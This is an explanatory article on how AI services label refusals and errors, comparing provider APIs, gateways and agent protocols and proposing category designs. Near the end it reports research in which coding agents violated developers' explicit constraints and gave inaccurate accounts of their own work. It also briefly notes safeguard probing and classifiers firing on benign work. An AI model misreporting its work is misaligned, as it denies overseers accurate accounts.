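# Published refusal and error categories for AI services: how to design, maintain, use and audit them

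## How a request to an AI service can fail, and who needs to know why

An AI service is a model that a company runs on its own computers and offers to others, either inside a product such as ChatGPT or through an application programming interface (API), which lets other people's software send requests and receive responses. A request can fail through a refusal, where the service declines a request it was able to process, or an error, where the service cannot process or complete the request because the input is malformed, the customer has used up an allowance or a server has failed. Some providers mark these outcomes with a label, a fixed, machine-readable value that places the outcome in a category. A provider's vocabulary is its full published set of labels, with their definitions and rules of use.

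Integrators, the developers and organisations that build products on someone else's AI service, write code that acts on the labels. Auditors, who work outside the product team, count and compare the labels to check whether the service behaves as its provider says. End users seldom see a label and instead see a message from the model or the integrator.

### Where a request can stop

Suppose a software company sells a code-review assistant that runs on Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models. A customer uploads a file and asks whether an attacker could exploit a memory bug in it.

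The API first checks that the request is well formed. If the assistant's code leaves out the result of a tool that the model called earlier, the API rejects the request with status code 400, the standard web code for a mistake by the sender. *Stop reasons and fallback*, a page of Anthropic's developer documentation, lists several such mistakes. If a well-formed request exceeds the account's rate limit, which caps how much a customer may send in a given time, the API returns status 429. A fault on Anthropic's servers produces status 500.

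The next possible point of failure is a safety classifier, a separate automated check that reads inputs or outputs and can stop a response. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, its recent models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5, have these classifiers, which can intervene before the model produces any output. A question about exploiting a bug could plausibly trigger one, since Anthropic warns that harmless cybersecurity work sometimes triggers its cybersecurity classifier. If no classifier intervenes, the model itself may decline in ordinary prose. A classifier may also cut off a useful answer partway through, in which case Anthropic tells integrators to discard the partial answer.

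The assistant may also rely on tools, such as a web search or a program that runs the customer's code. When a tool fails, the model usually receives the failure as more text and responds to it, so the customer may see an apology when a file reader breaks. Limits on tool use can also stop the work. By default, Anthropic allows ten rounds per request for tools on its own servers, then returns a paused response, which the integrator must send back before the model can finish. Agent software, which lets a model work through many steps in a row, often has its own turn limit. Anthropic notes that when an agent hits that limit, the last recorded stop reason may be the one for a normally completed turn.

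The answer can also be cut short, either because the integrator set a maximum length or because the conversation has filled the model's context window, the amount of text it can handle at once. Inputs can be truncated too. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, acknowledges that ChatGPT drops parts of very long conversations and that the user may not know which parts the model can still see. The customer with the memory bug might then get a confident review of a file when the model has seen only half of it.

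Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* lists three ways the company's API handles refusals. A classifier refusal arrives in a dedicated field of the response. Failures of "API input and copyright validation" arrive as 400 errors. A model-written refusal arrives as standard text.

An integrator could easily miss either kind of refusal. A classifier refusal returns status code 200, the code for success, so a dashboard that tracks only error rates will show no problem while customers get no answers. In a batch job, where the integrator submits many requests together, Anthropic reports a refused item as "succeeded". Refusals written by the model are even harder to find because no field distinguishes them from answers. Anthropic's documentation for its agent toolkit is imprecise about this. It describes the refusal field as the simplest way to detect when "the model declines a request", but according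 to the three-way table, the field catches classifier refusals and not the model's own.

### "Should not" and "cannot"

"Can't" may mean either that a rule forbids an AI service from answering a request it is able to answer, or that the service lacks something it needs, such as the file, the computing capacity or the skill. These problems need different remedies. Waiting a minute may fix a rate limit, but Anthropic warns that sending a refused request back to the same model usually brings another refusal. Not all refusals concern danger. For example, one of Anthropic's classifier categories covers help with building competing AI models, which its commercial terms restrict.

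Most refusals belong under "should not" and most errors under "cannot", but there are exceptions. Anthropic returns copyright validation under the same 400 code as a malformed request, although it sounds like a rule about what the service should produce. When a model lacks the skill for a task, it usually writes a weak answer or a sentence about its limits, and the API records a completed response instead of an error.

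An API can report a capacity shortage as a refusal. Anthropic lets integrators set up a second model to answer requests that a classifier stopped on the first. If the second model is over its rate limit, the API skips the attempt and returns the original refusal, with a hint naming the model to retry. An integrator who reads only the refusal will blame policy for what was partly a capacity problem. In a consumer product, a shortage may not appear as a failure. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that from March 2026 paying ChatGPT users who reached their limit on GPT-5.4 Thinking would get answers from the smaller GPT-5.4 mini.

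### Partial answers

Refusal and compliance used to be easier to tell apart. OpenAI trained its earlier production models to either fully comply with a sensitive prompt or fully refuse it, depending on the intent the prompt seemed to show. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, show how brittle this approach was with two requests to o3, then one of OpenAI's reasoning models. Both asked for the same technical details about igniting a firework charge from a distance. The model gave a full set of figures when the request was phrased like an engineering exercise, but replied "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" when the wording was blunter.

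The remedy, which OpenAI introduced with GPT-5 in August 2025, was safe-completion training. It shifts the judgement from the request to the response. In the first stage the model learns from worked examples to choose among a direct answer, a safe-completion (general guidance with the operational detail left out) and a refusal that gives a brief rationale and points to alternatives. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, two automated graders score every response between 0 and 1, one for safety (*s*) and one for helpfulness (*h*), and the reward is their product:

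*r* = *h* × *s*

Detailed instructions for causing harm may be very helpful to the person asking, but they receive no reward because their safety score, *s*, is 0. A bare "no" is completely safe (*s* = 1) but receives little reward because its helpfulness score, *h*, is low. The grader for *h* gives credit for carrying out the task and for indirect help, including useful alternatives and a well-reasoned refusal. A response that declines the task can therefore receive a high reward if it gives the user such indirect help.

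GPT-5's reply to the engineering version of the fireworks question could reasonably be classified as either "refused" or "answered". It first declines to give currents, battery types or misfire probabilities, then refers the user to the relevant safety standards and the manufacturer's data, and offers to draft a checklist for suppliers and a circuit model with symbols in place of numbers. OpenAI's own four-point scale for helpfulness does not settle the question. A flat refusal scores 1 and a full answer scores 4, but a score of 3 covers both a response that does part of the task and one that does none of it but offers concrete alternatives.

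*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* suggests that safe-completion training changes responses substantially. OpenAI tested the method on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic, using among others a pair of models that differed only in their safety training. On malicious prompts, the helpfulness of safe responses rose by more than one point on a four-point scale. Human reviewers also compared the pair on requests about illicit behaviour, without seeing OpenAI's policy. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of cases and the refusal-trained model in 30%, and rated the two about equally safe (0.90 against 0.87). OpenAI ran these tests itself and used a reasoning model for most of the grading, so the exact figures should be treated with some caution. The direction of the change matters more to anyone who counts refusals, because many responses that would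 once have been outright refusals now include some content.

Restraint also becomes harder to see when the model answers. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, the blog post that accompanied the paper, says the training makes models more conservative about risky content "even when they do comply". An answer may leave out a step with no notice that anything is missing.

OpenAI seems to have kept to safe completion since adopting it as the refusal style in its *Model Spec* in September 2025. Its notes on revisions up to August 2026 mention no return to the old style, but they record what OpenAI intends, which is weaker evidence than a measurement of what its newer models do. Researchers have meanwhile tried other designs. *ALTSTEER* (2026) preserves the refusal boundary and steers the text of the response towards explanation and constructive alternatives. That would make labelling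 easier, since there is still a definite refusal to label. Classifier refusals, the plainest kind, are still all-or-nothing and come with a label. Graded refusals come as unmarked prose, although they are where a reader most needs help.

### What developers promise to disclose

OpenAI's written commitments are more explicit about admitting a failure than about explaining it. Under the October 27, 2025 edition of the *Model Spec*, which OpenAI has since revised, an assistant that cannot fulfil an instruction should say so and then attempt the remaining instructions, or refuse if there is no way to proceed. The rule appears in a discussion of requests beyond the assistant's capabilities, so it applies most clearly when the assistant is unable, rather than unwilling, to comply. It is also subject to a separate section on not revealing privileged information, so a model working under confidential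 instructions may have to admit that it will not do something without giving the reason.

OpenAI promises users of its own consumer products "transparency into the important rules and reasons behind our models' behavior", and says it provides this mainly through the *Model Spec*. The *Model Spec* publishes the rules, but a customer whose request is refused still has to guess which one applied. OpenAI encourages, but does not require, developers who build on its API to follow the same principle. Those developers may not know what system messages OpenAI has added to a conversation, and they see the model's hidden reasoning at most in summary.

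The *Model Spec* is also a target, since OpenAI states in it that its production models do not yet fully reflect the text. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the document as OpenAI's formal framework for model behaviour, and adds that some of its commitments concern training intent and deployment constraints, which go beyond behaviour that can be measured directly. An auditor who sends test requests can check whether a model admits that it is declining, but would find it much harder to establish from outside whether OpenAI kept a promise about its own hidden messages. The August 2026 revision added a section on what a model cannot do, titled "Be clear about capabilities and limits".

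Anthropic's documentation makes a narrower, more concrete commitment to integrators. When a classifier refuses a request, the response has fields for the policy area and a short written explanation. Both are empty when the refusal fits no named category, and Anthropic describes that empty value as normal and permanent. The commitment does not cover refusals written by the model, for which integrators have only the model's text.

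### What "I can't help with that" leaves out

Suppose the assistant tells the customer with the memory bug, "I can't help with that." The model may have written the sentence, or the integrator's code may display it whenever anything goes wrong. At least five events could have caused this reply, and each needs to be handled differently.

| What happened | What the customer could do | What the integrator could do | What the auditor should record |
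|---|---|---|---|
| The model judged the request harmful | Explain the purpose, or ask for less detail | Review the prompt, or try another model | Model-written refusal |
| A safety classifier stopped the request | Ask the integrator for another route | Set up a fallback | Classifier refusal, with its policy area |
| The integrator's instructions exclude security questions | Use a different product | Widen the instructions, or state the limit openly | The integrator's restriction, not the provider's |
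| The file reader failed | Upload the file again | Repair the tool | Error |
| The account reached its rate limit | Wait | Slow the traffic or buy capacity | Error, outside the refusal rate |

If a failed request returns only a generic sentence, the customer may spend ten minutes rewording a request whose file never loaded. The integrator cannot write code that chooses whether to retry, fix the request or switch models. An auditor who counts such sentences will count outages together with policy refusals, and could report that a service became more restrictive in a month when it was only overloaded. A label for the kind of outcome would prevent these problems, even if it gave no further reason.

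A program would need a fixed label to identify refusals reliably, because their wording varies. Anthropic warns integrators that the wording of its explanations may change, so they should display the text rather than parse it. A program that searches for "I can't" will miss a refusal phrased as a polite redirection and wrongly flag an answer that declines to give one detail but supplies the rest.

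A broad refusal category is enough for an integrator to tell a refusal from a fault, and it reveals much less than the rule or threshold behind it. Even so, if an honest integrator can learn from a label which classifier fired, so can someone testing the safeguards for weak spots, which is an argument for disclosing less. Anthropic clearly has such people in mind, since it charges for refusals in certain policy areas even when the model has produced no output, to disrupt attempts to get round its safeguards at scale. It still names the policy area in those cases.

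## The refusal and error labels that AI services publish now

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services (AWS) publish labels for requests that they refuse or cannot complete. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sell access to their own models. Microsoft offers OpenAI's models on its Azure cloud with its own content filters. AWS's Bedrock offers models from many companies, including Anthropic's Claude, through a shared API.

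AI services' lists of labels have less in common than one might expect. Every successful response from Claude has a stop reason, a value that records why the model stopped, and Anthropic defines seven. The model may have finished (`end_turn`), reached a length limit (`max_tokens` or `model_context_window_exceeded`), produced a stop string set by the integrator (`stop_sequence`), called a tool (`tool_use`), reached the limit on server tools (`pause_turn`) or declined (`refusal`). AWS's *MessageStopEvent* lists nine values for Bedrock, none of which is `refusal`. OpenAI has no single field of this kind and marks some refusals inside the message, some as incomplete responses and some as errors, such as the blocks on suspected hacking in OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*. The entries for Gemini, Google's family of models, follow its 2025 API reference.

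| Provider | Main labels | What sets them | Success or error | Left unlabelled | What can change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | `stop_reason`, including `refusal`; `stop_details.category`: `cyber`, `bio`, `frontier_llm`, `reasoning_extraction`, `general_harms` or null | Safety classifiers, for refusals | Success (200) for classifier refusals; 400 for failed input checks | Refusals the model writes | New values; wording of explanations |
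| OpenAI | A refusal field in the message; `incomplete_details.reason`, including `content_filter`; error codes, including `cyber_policy` | The model, content filters and account monitoring | Success for refusal text; incomplete response for filtered output; error for policy codes | Refusals in ordinary prose; the policy area in most cases | New values in some fields; enforcement criteria |
| Google Gemini | `finishReason`, including `SAFETY`, `RECITATION`, `BLOCKLIST`, `PROHIBITED_CONTENT` and `SPII`; `blockReason` for prompts | Filters on prompts and outputs | Success (200) | Refusals the model writes | More in the beta API than in the stable one |
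| Microsoft Azure | Harm categories with severity levels | Content filters that the customer can adjust | Error for blocked content | Refusals the model writes | The customer's thresholds |
| AWS Bedrock | `stopReason`, including `guardrail_intervened` and `content_filtered` | The model's service or the customer's filter | Success | Refusals the model writes; the difference between blocking and masking | The list of values |

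In Google's list, `RECITATION` marks output too close to existing text, and `SPII` stands for sensitive personally identifiable information.

### Labels that name a policy area

In a classifier refusal from Claude, the `stop_details.category` field gives the policy area. Anthropic uses `cyber` for requests that could enable cyber harm, such as malware or exploit development, and `bio` for requests that could enable biological harm, such as dangerous lab methods. `frontier_llm` covers requests for help developing competing AI models, and `reasoning_extraction` covers requests for the model to reproduce its internal reasoning in its answer. Other areas of the usage policy fall under `general_harms`.

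The category assigned to a refusal is weak evidence of bad intent. Anthropic warns that benign work can trigger `cyber`, `bio`, `frontier_llm` and `general_harms`. It gives no such warning for `reasoning_extraction`, but its examples of what triggers that category are ordinary prompting habits, such as asking for a scratchpad section before the answer or a "reasoning" field in structured output. An integrator who puts one such line in a system prompt (the standing instructions that accompany a conversation) could plausibly trigger the category on many requests.

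The vocabulary has two catch-all categories, `general_harms` and the permanent empty value, null. `general_harms` already covers the usage-policy areas that have no name of their own, so it is unclear what null would cover. It may be for refusals that aren't based on any usage-policy area, but Anthropic does not explain the boundary. Two people counting "other" refusals could get different totals if only one of them includes both values.

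Azure's labels also show how severe the content is. Microsoft uses four core categories, which are hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and rates each as safe, low, medium or high. The filter blocks a request when its content exceeds a category's severity threshold. Customers can change the thresholds, so a violence block on one company's system may reflect a stricter setting rather than a worse request. Gemini's safety ratings look similar but, according to Google's 2025 documentation, they give the probability that content is unsafe, not its severity. A mild insult that is clearly harassment could therefore get a higher rating than an ambiguous request with much worse consequences.

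OpenAI names the policy area less often, though its `cyber_policy` code does so for hacking. OpenAI may block an end user over risky biology or chemistry, and that user's later requests then return an "identifier blocked" error, which doesn't name the subject. In May 2026, the error list in OpenAI's *Cancel a response* had eighteen codes, mostly for faulty image files. One of them, `image_content_policy_violation`, means that an image broke a content policy but doesn't specify which part of it.

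### Success or error

A classifier refusal from Claude returns HTTP status 200 because Anthropic separates the reason a model stopped from a failure to process the request. The distinction is sound, but Anthropic's sample code blurs it by printing "Claude was unable to process this request" when the stop reason is `refusal`.

OpenAI and Microsoft report comparable blocks as errors. If the maker of the code-review assistant also ran it on one of OpenAI's models with cybersecurity safeguards, an error dashboard could count that model's blocks but not Claude's.

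Azure may report filtered prompts and filtered completions differently. Microsoft describes an error response for both, but in Azure's 2025 API a filtered prompt returned status 400, while a filtered completion could arrive as a successful response with the finish reason `content_filter`.

Status codes are even less useful when the integrator streams a response, receiving it piece by piece. The service sends the status before the text, so a later error cannot change it. Anthropic's *Claude API errors* warns that an error can follow a 200 status in a stream, and OpenAI notes that a `cyber_policy` error may arrive partway through one.

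### One label for different events

OpenAI uses `cyber_policy` for both a blocked request and a suspended customer. For most organisations, the code appears after suspicious activity has passed certain thresholds and OpenAI has temporarily revoked access to the model, so even a harmless request can fail. Organisations with zero data retention, which limits what OpenAI stores, can also get the code because a check flagged a single request. If the integrator has not given OpenAI a separate identifier for each end user, one person's activity can cause the whole organisation to lose access, and the customer who sees the error may not have caused it.

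In Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic's hosted service for agents that work through long tasks, `end_turn` does not always mean that a turn was completed. Anthropic's *Session event stream* lists three reasons for a session to go idle: `end_turn`, `requires_action` (a tool call needs an answer) and `budget_reached`. An interrupted turn also ends with `end_turn`, and Anthropic notes elsewhere that a refused turn can too.

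Anthropic therefore tells integrators to treat a turn as refused if either `stop_reason.type` or `stop_details.type` is `refusal`. This test would miss a refused turn where `stop_reason.type` is `end_turn` and `stop_details.type` is empty. Anthropic says each of these can occur on a refused turn but doesn't say whether both can occur on the same turn.

Other software can inherit the ambiguity. Apache Airflow is an open-source program for scheduling data-processing jobs. According to a comment in its *Source code for airflow.providers.anthropic.hooks.anthropic*, an idle session means "the agent finished its turn", which for an autonomous run counts as done. The code has a separate constant for sessions that stopped at their budget. Any program that relied on the idle status alone would record a refused turn as finished work.

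On Bedrock, the stop reason `guardrail_intervened` covers both blocked requests and usable answers. A guardrail is a filter that the customer configures. AWS's *Include a guardrail with the Converse API* gives the example of a music app whose guardrail blocks any mention of heavy metal and returns an apology that the customer wrote in advance. A guardrail can also mask personal details, for instance by replacing a name and an email address in an otherwise normal answer.

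To tell masking from blocking, the integrator must turn on the trace, an optional record of what the guardrail found. The trace contains the unmasked names and addresses, so AWS advises integrators to treat it as sensitive and keep it out of ordinary logs. An integrator who turns tracing off for privacy cannot tell refusals from edited answers.

Ordinary error codes can be just as broad. On Anthropic's API, status 429 may mean that a customer has hit a rate limit, which clears in a moment, or a monthly spending cap, which keeps producing the error until access resumes. If a customer reaches a spending limit it set for itself, the API usually returns 400, the same status as for a malformed request.

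### Refusals and failures without a label

The largest gap in the published labels concerns refusals that the model writes. OpenAI has done the most to close it. In August 2024 it added a refusal field for structured outputs, a feature that lets an integrator make the model answer in a fixed format. A refusal would break the format, so the API puts it in a separate field. Outside structured outputs, the model can still refuse in ordinary text.

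Anthropic has published two incompatible accounts of how its API labels Claude's refusals. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026), a guide Anthropic published in June, states that classifier blocks and the model's own refusals both appear with the stop reason `refusal`. According to Anthropic's current documentation, the model's own refusals arrive as standard text. The API may have changed since June, or the guide may have been wrong. The current documentation is the better authority for present behaviour, but the discrepancy makes older figures harder to interpret. If the guide was right at the time, some `refusal` responses in a June log came from the model itself and not from a classifier.

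OpenAI's checks can also stop a request without an obvious label. When a user may be breaking its policies, OpenAI sometimes takes the mild first step of delaying a streamed response while it runs additional checks. If a check fails, the request stops and no text appears. OpenAI gives no specific code for this outcome in its description of the process, so an integrator might mistake it for a dropped connection.

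Some failures have a label that suggests success. Claude sometimes returns an empty answer labelled `end_turn`, typically after a tool has returned its result. Anthropic attributes this to the model treating its turn as complete, often because the integrator added text right after the tool's result. The log would show a normal ending even though the customer would see a blank screen.

AWS says that a guardrail set up through the Converse API does not evaluate tool definitions, the arguments that the model writes for tools, or the results that tools return. Forbidden material in those fields does not produce `guardrail_intervened`, so a low count of that label may be due to the fields that the guardrail does not check.

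### What providers promise to keep stable

In *API versions*, Anthropic promises to preserve existing input and output parameters within any given version, but reserves the right to add values to fixed lists and change the conditions for specific error types. A program can therefore rely on `stop_reason` being present, but not on its list of possible values staying at seven. Anthropic makes no separate promise that a value will keep its exact meaning.

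The category list had three named entries in the June guide and now has five. The latest API version, dated 2026-10-21, removes several request parameters and renames administrative fields, but its list of changes includes no refusal labels. Version 2023-06-01 removed two response values, `exception` and `truncated`.

Anthropic calls the wording of the explanations "not stable", and it has already changed. Bricken and colleagues showed a cyber refusal whose explanation mentioned "restrictions on violative cyber content" and Anthropic's usage policy. The current example has a shorter sentence about enabling cyber harm. Both have the category `cyber`, which is the part a program can compare across months.

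OpenAI explicitly leaves at least one set of values open-ended. Its Responses API has an optional classification for actions under review, with values for potentially unintended data transfers, data access and destructive activity, plus "other". OpenAI states that "clients must accept additional values". The four reasons for an incomplete response are `max_output_tokens`, `max_messages`, `content_filter` and `steered`. `steered` appears to concern control of the response rather than a safety refusal, although its definition refers to a "safe output boundary".

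OpenAI's response object also records some of the conditions under which a response ran. Its `access_programs` field shows whether the customer had standard cybersecurity access or access through one of two special programmes, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Two identical requests may fall under different access rules, so this field helps explain differences in outcome that the refusal label alone would not.

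AWS's list has grown from six values in the older Java programming kit, documented in AWS's *StopReason*, to nine in the current API. The new values are `malformed_model_output`, `malformed_tool_use` and `model_context_window_exceeded`. All three describe technical failures, so the error labels have become more specific while the refusal labels haven't changed.

In 2025, Google offered a stable API version, v1, and a v1beta version in which it might make breaking changes. On Azure, block rates can change while the labels stay the same, because customers can adjust the filter themselves. A company that lowers a threshold in March may see its block rate double in April.

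### Gateways and software kits

A gateway is a service that passes requests to many providers and returns their replies to the integrator in one format. OpenRouter is a gateway that offers an API in the style of OpenAI's. Its *Error Handling* describes the codes in this API as a "reduced mapping" of OpenRouter's internal error types. For example, the API returns `invalid_prompt` both when a conversation is too long and when a request is invalid for another reason.

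Some of the merged codes are misleading. OpenRouter returns `image_content_policy_violation`, with status 400, for any input or output that a content filter has flagged, including text. It uses `server_error` for authentication failures as well as for overloaded providers and timeouts, so an integrator could wait for a server to recover when the problem is an invalid key. Alongside the merged codes, OpenRouter includes an `error_type` field, which it calls canonical. In May 2026 OpenRouter labelled the whole API as beta and warned of breaking changes.

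Kindo, another gateway, changes less. According to Kindo's *Responses API errors*, it converts errors from the model provider into OpenAI's format but keeps the original status and message. This preserves errors well but doesn't help with refusals returned as successful responses, because there is no error to convert.

Services that share a response format do not always share a list of values either. The Russian company Yandex uses the same format as OpenAI, but Yandex's *Get a response by ID* lists only two reasons for an incomplete response, `max_output_tokens` and `content_filter`. Software written for one service will run on the other, but may never receive half of the values it was written to handle.

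The same problem arises in software kits that run inside the integrator's own program. Strands Agents' *Type Alias StopReason*, from an open-source kit for building agents, lists seven stop reasons, including `contentFiltered` and `guardrailIntervened`. The type also accepts any other string, so it allows new values from providers but doesn't guarantee that two providers' refusals will have the same name.

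### OpenTelemetry, MCP and A2A

OpenTelemetry is an open standard for recording what software does. Its conventions for generative AI include an attribute for finish reasons, `gen_ai.response.finish_reasons`, and a general attribute, `error.type`, for operations that fail. The 2025 conventions suggested five finish reasons for recorded messages, `stop`, `length`, `content_filter`, `tool_call` and `error`, but allowed other strings. The project gave these conventions the status "Development", meaning they could still change in incompatible ways.

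Agent protocols also have labels, but these describe tasks and tool calls rather than the model's own output. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, connects models to outside tools. In its November 2025 revision, a call to an unknown tool or a malformed request produces a protocol error with a numeric code. If a tool fails while running, it returns an ordinary result with the field `isError` set to true. A missing file and a policy refusal inside the tool would therefore both get the same label.

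Rejection in MCP usually refers to a person's decision. A tool server can ask the user's application to run a model for it. If the user says no, the server receives an error, which in the specification's example states that the user rejected the request. A server that asks the user for information can receive the answer `decline`. Neither label was designed for a model or classifier that refuses a request. MCP identifies each revision by date, and the application and server agree on a revision when they connect, so a label can keep an old meaning for as long as both support the revision that uses it.

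Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that Google launched in 2025 for agents that delegate work to each other, comes closer to a common refusal label. Version 0.3, from July 2025, has separate task states for `failed`, `canceled` and `rejected`. An agent may reject a task at the start or later, after determining that it can't or won't proceed, so an agent without the right tool and an agent with a policy objection may both report `rejected`. By convention, version numbers below 1.0 also allow for breaking changes.

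### Translating a cyber refusal

Suppose a classifier stops the question about the memory bug before Claude writes anything. In Anthropic's example, the response has status 200, the stop reason `refusal`, the category `cyber` and a sentence explaining that the request could enable cyber harm. The content is empty, and the usage record shows 412 input tokens (the units of text a model processes) and no output tokens. An integrator can tell from this that the service declined the request, which policy area the refusal falls under and that no partial answer exists.

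The table gives the closest match in each common layer, judging by the published definitions. A particular product may make a different choice.

| Common layer | Closest match | What survives | What the standard label loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI-style response | Incomplete, with `content_filter` | A filter stopped the response | `cyber`, the explanation |
| Bedrock's Converse API | `content_filtered` | A filter stopped the response | `cyber`, the explanation |
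| OpenRouter's error codes | `image_content_policy_violation`, status 400 | A content filter was involved | `cyber`, the success status, the fact that the request was text |
| Strands Agents | `contentFiltered`, or the original string `refusal` | The kind of outcome | `cyber`, the explanation |
| OpenTelemetry | `content_filter`, or the original string `refusal` | The kind of outcome | `cyber`, the explanation |
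| MCP | A tool result with `isError` set to true | Something went wrong, perhaps with the explanation as text | `cyber`, the difference between refusal and error |
| A2A | `rejected` | The agent did not do the task | `cyber`, the difference between "can't" and "won't" |

The Bedrock row involves the most guesswork. AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1* confirms that a classifier block returns `refusal` and its category, and tells customers to handle that value as a "primary response path" because this model refuses materially more often than earlier Claude models. The page lists Converse as a supported API but doesn't specify which of Converse's nine values a refusal becomes. `guardrail_intervened` would be a poor choice because it would attribute Anthropic's decision to the customer's own filter.

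A gateway that used OpenAI's `cyber_policy` for Claude would preserve the topic, but it would turn a successful response into an error and could falsely suggest that OpenAI had suspended the customer's access.

A response can lose more information at each layer it passes through. If the assistant runs as an MCP tool inside a larger A2A agent, Claude's `refusal` may first become `isError`. The outer agent may then look for another tool, find none and report `failed`. The log then shows an error, even though the service could have processed the original request but refused.

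Once a gateway translates `cyber` or `bio` to `content_filter`, nobody can recover the original category from the label. Several of the layers can carry the category elsewhere. Bedrock's AWS stop event has an optional field for additional data from the model, OpenTelemetry permits custom attributes, and MCP and A2A messages can include structured data. None of these reserves a standard place for a refusal category, so the sender and the receiver must agree on where to put it.

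## Choosing the categories

Many published labels are hard to translate because each one combines several kinds of information. OpenAI's `cyber_policy`, for example, combines the subject of a request with the customer's standing. Designers who start by listing plausible codes will probably repeat this mistake. It is safer to first list what readers of the label need to know, then choose a separate set of values for each item.

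### Four questions

An integrator needs to know what happened, which component made the decision, why, and what the caller can do next. The service refused the question about the memory bug because a safety classifier judged that it fell under the policy on cyber harm, and the integrator could send the request to a fallback model. If Claude had written the refusal itself, the outcome and the reason might be the same, and only the component would differ.

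A single field is a poor way to record outcome, component and ground together. With three outcomes, five components and ten grounds, it would need up to 150 codes to cover every combination, while three separate fields need only 18 values in total. A designer who wants a single field with a short list of codes has to merge combinations, which loses some of the information.

Research on failures supports separating the outcome from the ground. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines 20,574 sessions in which developers worked with AI coding agents. It identifies 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to its work, and labels the symptom and cause of each, among other things. Only 0.34% of episodes went into the catch-all category for symptoms, while 26.85% had their cause labelled "cannot determine". A single label combining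 symptom and cause could have left more than a quarter of the episodes unclassified, even though the symptom was nearly always clear. Two researchers who independently labelled 100 episodes also agreed more often on the symptom (79%) than on the cause (65%). A service should therefore always report the outcome, but be free to leave the ground unknown.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, classify responses in layers. They sent 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 models and first recorded whether the response delivered all, part or none of what the user wanted. For responses that delivered none of it, they then recorded the stated rationale and features of the wording, such as an apology or an offer of other help. The first layer depends on what the response delivers because a model may announce a refusal and then do the task anyway. For the same reason, a service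 needs to define its refusal categories by what the response delivers.

The models complied fully or partly in 21% of cases and replied without complying in 77%. In the other 2%, a safety filter blocked the request and the API returned an error. Li and colleagues excluded those cases because their taxonomy describes the model's wording, and an error from the filter has no wording from the model. A service has to categorize these cases too, so it needs a field that records which component, such as the model or a safety filter, declined the request.

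### Lists of hazards

Lists of AI hazards classify what a request is about, so they are not ready-made refusal vocabularies. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024) derives 314 risk categories from eight government and 16 company policies. It groups these into 45 broader categories, then 16, then four. *AILuminate* (2025), a safety benchmark from the independent organisation MLCommons, has a shorter list of hazards and is meant to give industry, academia and regulators a common language.

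A question about malware belongs to the same hazard category whether the service answers it, refuses it or times out, so an auditor would learn little about how a service behaved from a hazard code alone. Responses can vary even when the subject is the same. Li and colleagues found that models declined 95% of requests about violent crimes but only 47% of requests for specialised advice, and that compliance with the same 200 prompts ranged from 8% for one model to 38% for another.

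Hazard codes are useful in a policy-area field that a service fills in only when it refuses on policy grounds. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026), which covers training a small safety classifier, argues for borrowing a public list because verdicts based on an improvised one can't be compared across systems or cited. The paper also illustrates a drawback of borrowing. It merges AILuminate's 12 hazards into seven categories so that each has enough training examples, then maps each category back to its original codes for benchmarking. If a category covers two hazards, the mapping can't recover which one was present.

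The classifier's categories also differ from the standard in places. One extends AILuminate's specialised-advice hazard to other harmful advice, and the list omits elections and disinformation because that part of the standard is still unstable. Providers would also need some categories of their own, such as Anthropic's `frontier_llm`, which protects a commercial interest and has no obvious place in a list of public hazards. A provider could reasonably use AILuminate's codes where they fit and mark its own additions as local, so that nobody mistakes them for part of the standard.

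### Failures that are not refusals

For errors, the closest research model is MAST, a 2025 taxonomy of how systems of cooperating AI agents fail. According to Tang and colleagues, it has 14 failure modes derived from 1,642 records of agents working in five software frameworks. The modes include repeating a step, losing the conversation history, failing to ask for clarification and ignoring another agent's input.

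These categories suit an engineer who can read the whole record afterwards. A service has to assign its label when the response ends, and it rarely has the evidence to report that one agent ignored another. The modes also depend on how the system is built, so a published vocabulary that copied MAST would be tied to one architecture. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) examines agents that work for different principals and keep their information private. It maps its failure modes approximately onto MAST's, and several of them can share one MAST mode. Three MAST modes, including the loss of conversation history, have no counterpart because they require agents that share a process.

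Error labels should therefore cover only what the service can observe, such as an invalid input, an exhausted allowance, a failed tool or a server fault. These errors are a small part of what goes wrong. In the coding sessions, malformed commands and tool calls, which software can often detect, appeared in 2.87% of the episodes. The agent violated a developer's explicit constraints in 38.33% and reported its own work inaccurately in 22.58%. An API would probably have recorded most of those violations and inaccurate reports as normal completions. Providers should define a successful outcome to mean only that the service finished its response.

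### Definitions and precedence

Each definition should state what belongs in the category, what does not, and how to classify at least one borderline case. MLCommons tried to make its categories mutually exclusive in *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024). In *Cannot or Should Not?* (2024), von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues began with the same aim for refusals but abandoned it. They collected refusals from public training datasets and developed 16 categories, divided between things a model should not do and things it cannot do. Human annotators then labelled 8,650 examples, starting from labels GPT-4o suggested.

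Von Recum and colleagues argue against mutually exclusive categories because, for almost any set, someone can construct a request that falls under several at once. For example, if a user asks a text-only model for a sexually explicit image, the content breaks a rule and the model cannot produce images. The researchers therefore let annotators assign as many categories as they thought fit.

Of the examples, 72.4% got one category and 25.5% got two, so a main label with an optional secondary label would have covered nearly 98% of them. The true share of mixed cases may be higher, because GPT-4o suggested one category per example and the annotators' progress was measured in finished examples, however many labels each had. A main label and an optional second one still seem a sensible compromise for a service. Software can branch on the main label, and an auditor can use the second to see when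 another category also applied.

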